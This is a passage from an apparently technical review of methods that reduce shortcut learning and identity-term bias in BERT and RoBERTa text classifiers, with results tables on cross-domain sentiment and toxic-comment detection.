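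Adding this penalty to the usual BERT classifier would have no effect on the words, because that classifier uses only the final CLS vector and the loss therefore has a gradient of exactly zero for every other token's final vector. The method needs a classifier that pools the final vectors of all tokens. Attributions also shrink as the predicted probability of the correct label rises, because the gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to the remaining error. At a probability of 0.995, the error is 0.005 and the squared attributions are tiny. EAR's gradient does not shrink in this way (author's own derivation).

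Harkare and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three of four kinds of text and tested it on the fourth, with eight random seeds. The table shows the absolute difference in F1 between the training domains and the new one, so smaller is better. The random version penalises randomly chosen tokens. The last column gives the result for the best of four established methods for training across domains.

| New domain | Attribution-guided | Random tokens | Best established method |
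|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Hotel reviews | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Tweets (Sentiment140) | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.238 |

Choosing tokens by attribution made a visible difference only on tweets, where it improved on random tokens by about 1.9 standard errors (author's own calculation), which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The method was clearly weaker than the best competing method on hotel reviews and statistically tied with it on tweets. Training took two to three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

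The measure is the absolute difference in F1 between domains, so a higher score in the new domain counts as a fault. On product reviews, for example, F1 was 0.935 in the new domain and 0.914 in the training domains. Harkare and colleagues also trained plain RoBERTa on one domain at a time rather than on three together, so their comparison with ordinary training cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of more varied data.

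The initial aim was to predict where a classifier would fail from how much its attributions change between domains. Three measures of this change had correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 with the actual drop in F1. Attribution may help somewhat in choosing words to penalise, but it was useless for predicting which domain would lower F1.

### Checking that a chosen word is a shortcut

High attribution does not show whether a token is a shortcut or a good reason for the prediction. In toxic-tweet detection, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) left out the words in a hate-speech lexicon and found that the most important remaining tokens in misclassified tweets included "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". A person has to decide that "@" is irrelevant, that "white" needs context and that "trash" may be a real insult.

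*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates more of this decision. A language model proposes patterns and writes each one as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. The method keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate samples. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut.

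On sentiment data, this test rejected every candidate. Ravuru and Srivastava had found 13 words that predicted the label well and occurred often enough to test. Removing them while keeping the sentiment changed the average probability by less than one percentage point. Words like "excellent" predict the label because they express the sentiment. Attribution-guided masking has no such check, so it can penalise these words.

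For toxic comments, they used the confirmed patterns to balance the data and then retrained BERT's last layer on it. This raised the lowest accuracy for any combination of group and label from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% an earlier study reached with hand-labelled groups. Using the ten words most associated with a label instead gave 64.8%. Those ten words were all insults, much like the low-entropy words listed in the EAR paper. The proposed patterns covered six of the eight labelled groups, but not men and women, so the method might well have missed "women" in the example tweet.

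### Words that a classifier needs

Suppressing a word can also remove information the classifier needs. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary for a prediction but not sufficient. It found that removing necessary features from a model's vectors significantly hurt performance.

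The word "women" is necessary to make the example tweet sexist. "New commentators are useless and ruin the football" is rude but not sexist, and a classifier that ignores "women" cannot tell the two apart. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) therefore treats relying too little on identity terms in openly hateful sentences as a fault, along with the more familiar one of flagging harmless sentences that mention them.

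In one experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava trained the classifier together with a simple model that saw only the suspected patterns, so that the classifier would learn from everything else. For all eight groups, this classifier was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones than a version that used the ten insults. They attribute this to stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity.

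*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) did the opposite, training BERT to attend to particular words. Annotators had marked the words that justified each offensive or hateful label, perhaps "women" and "useless" in the example. A penalty then pulled the CLS token's attention in one head of one layer towards the marked words. EAR would discourage this concentration, but only weakly, because it averages the heads.

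| Method | Macro F1 | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.674 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT with marked words | 0.682 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |

The higher BNSP AUC suggests that the classifier missed fewer attacks on the groups, but it became worse at separating hateful from harmless posts about the same group. The BPSN AUC hardly changed, so concentrating one head on chosen words did not noticeably increase the errors that EAR targets. The smaller differences may not be meaningful, because the BERT figures come from an earlier study and Eilertsen and colleagues made their own split of the data.
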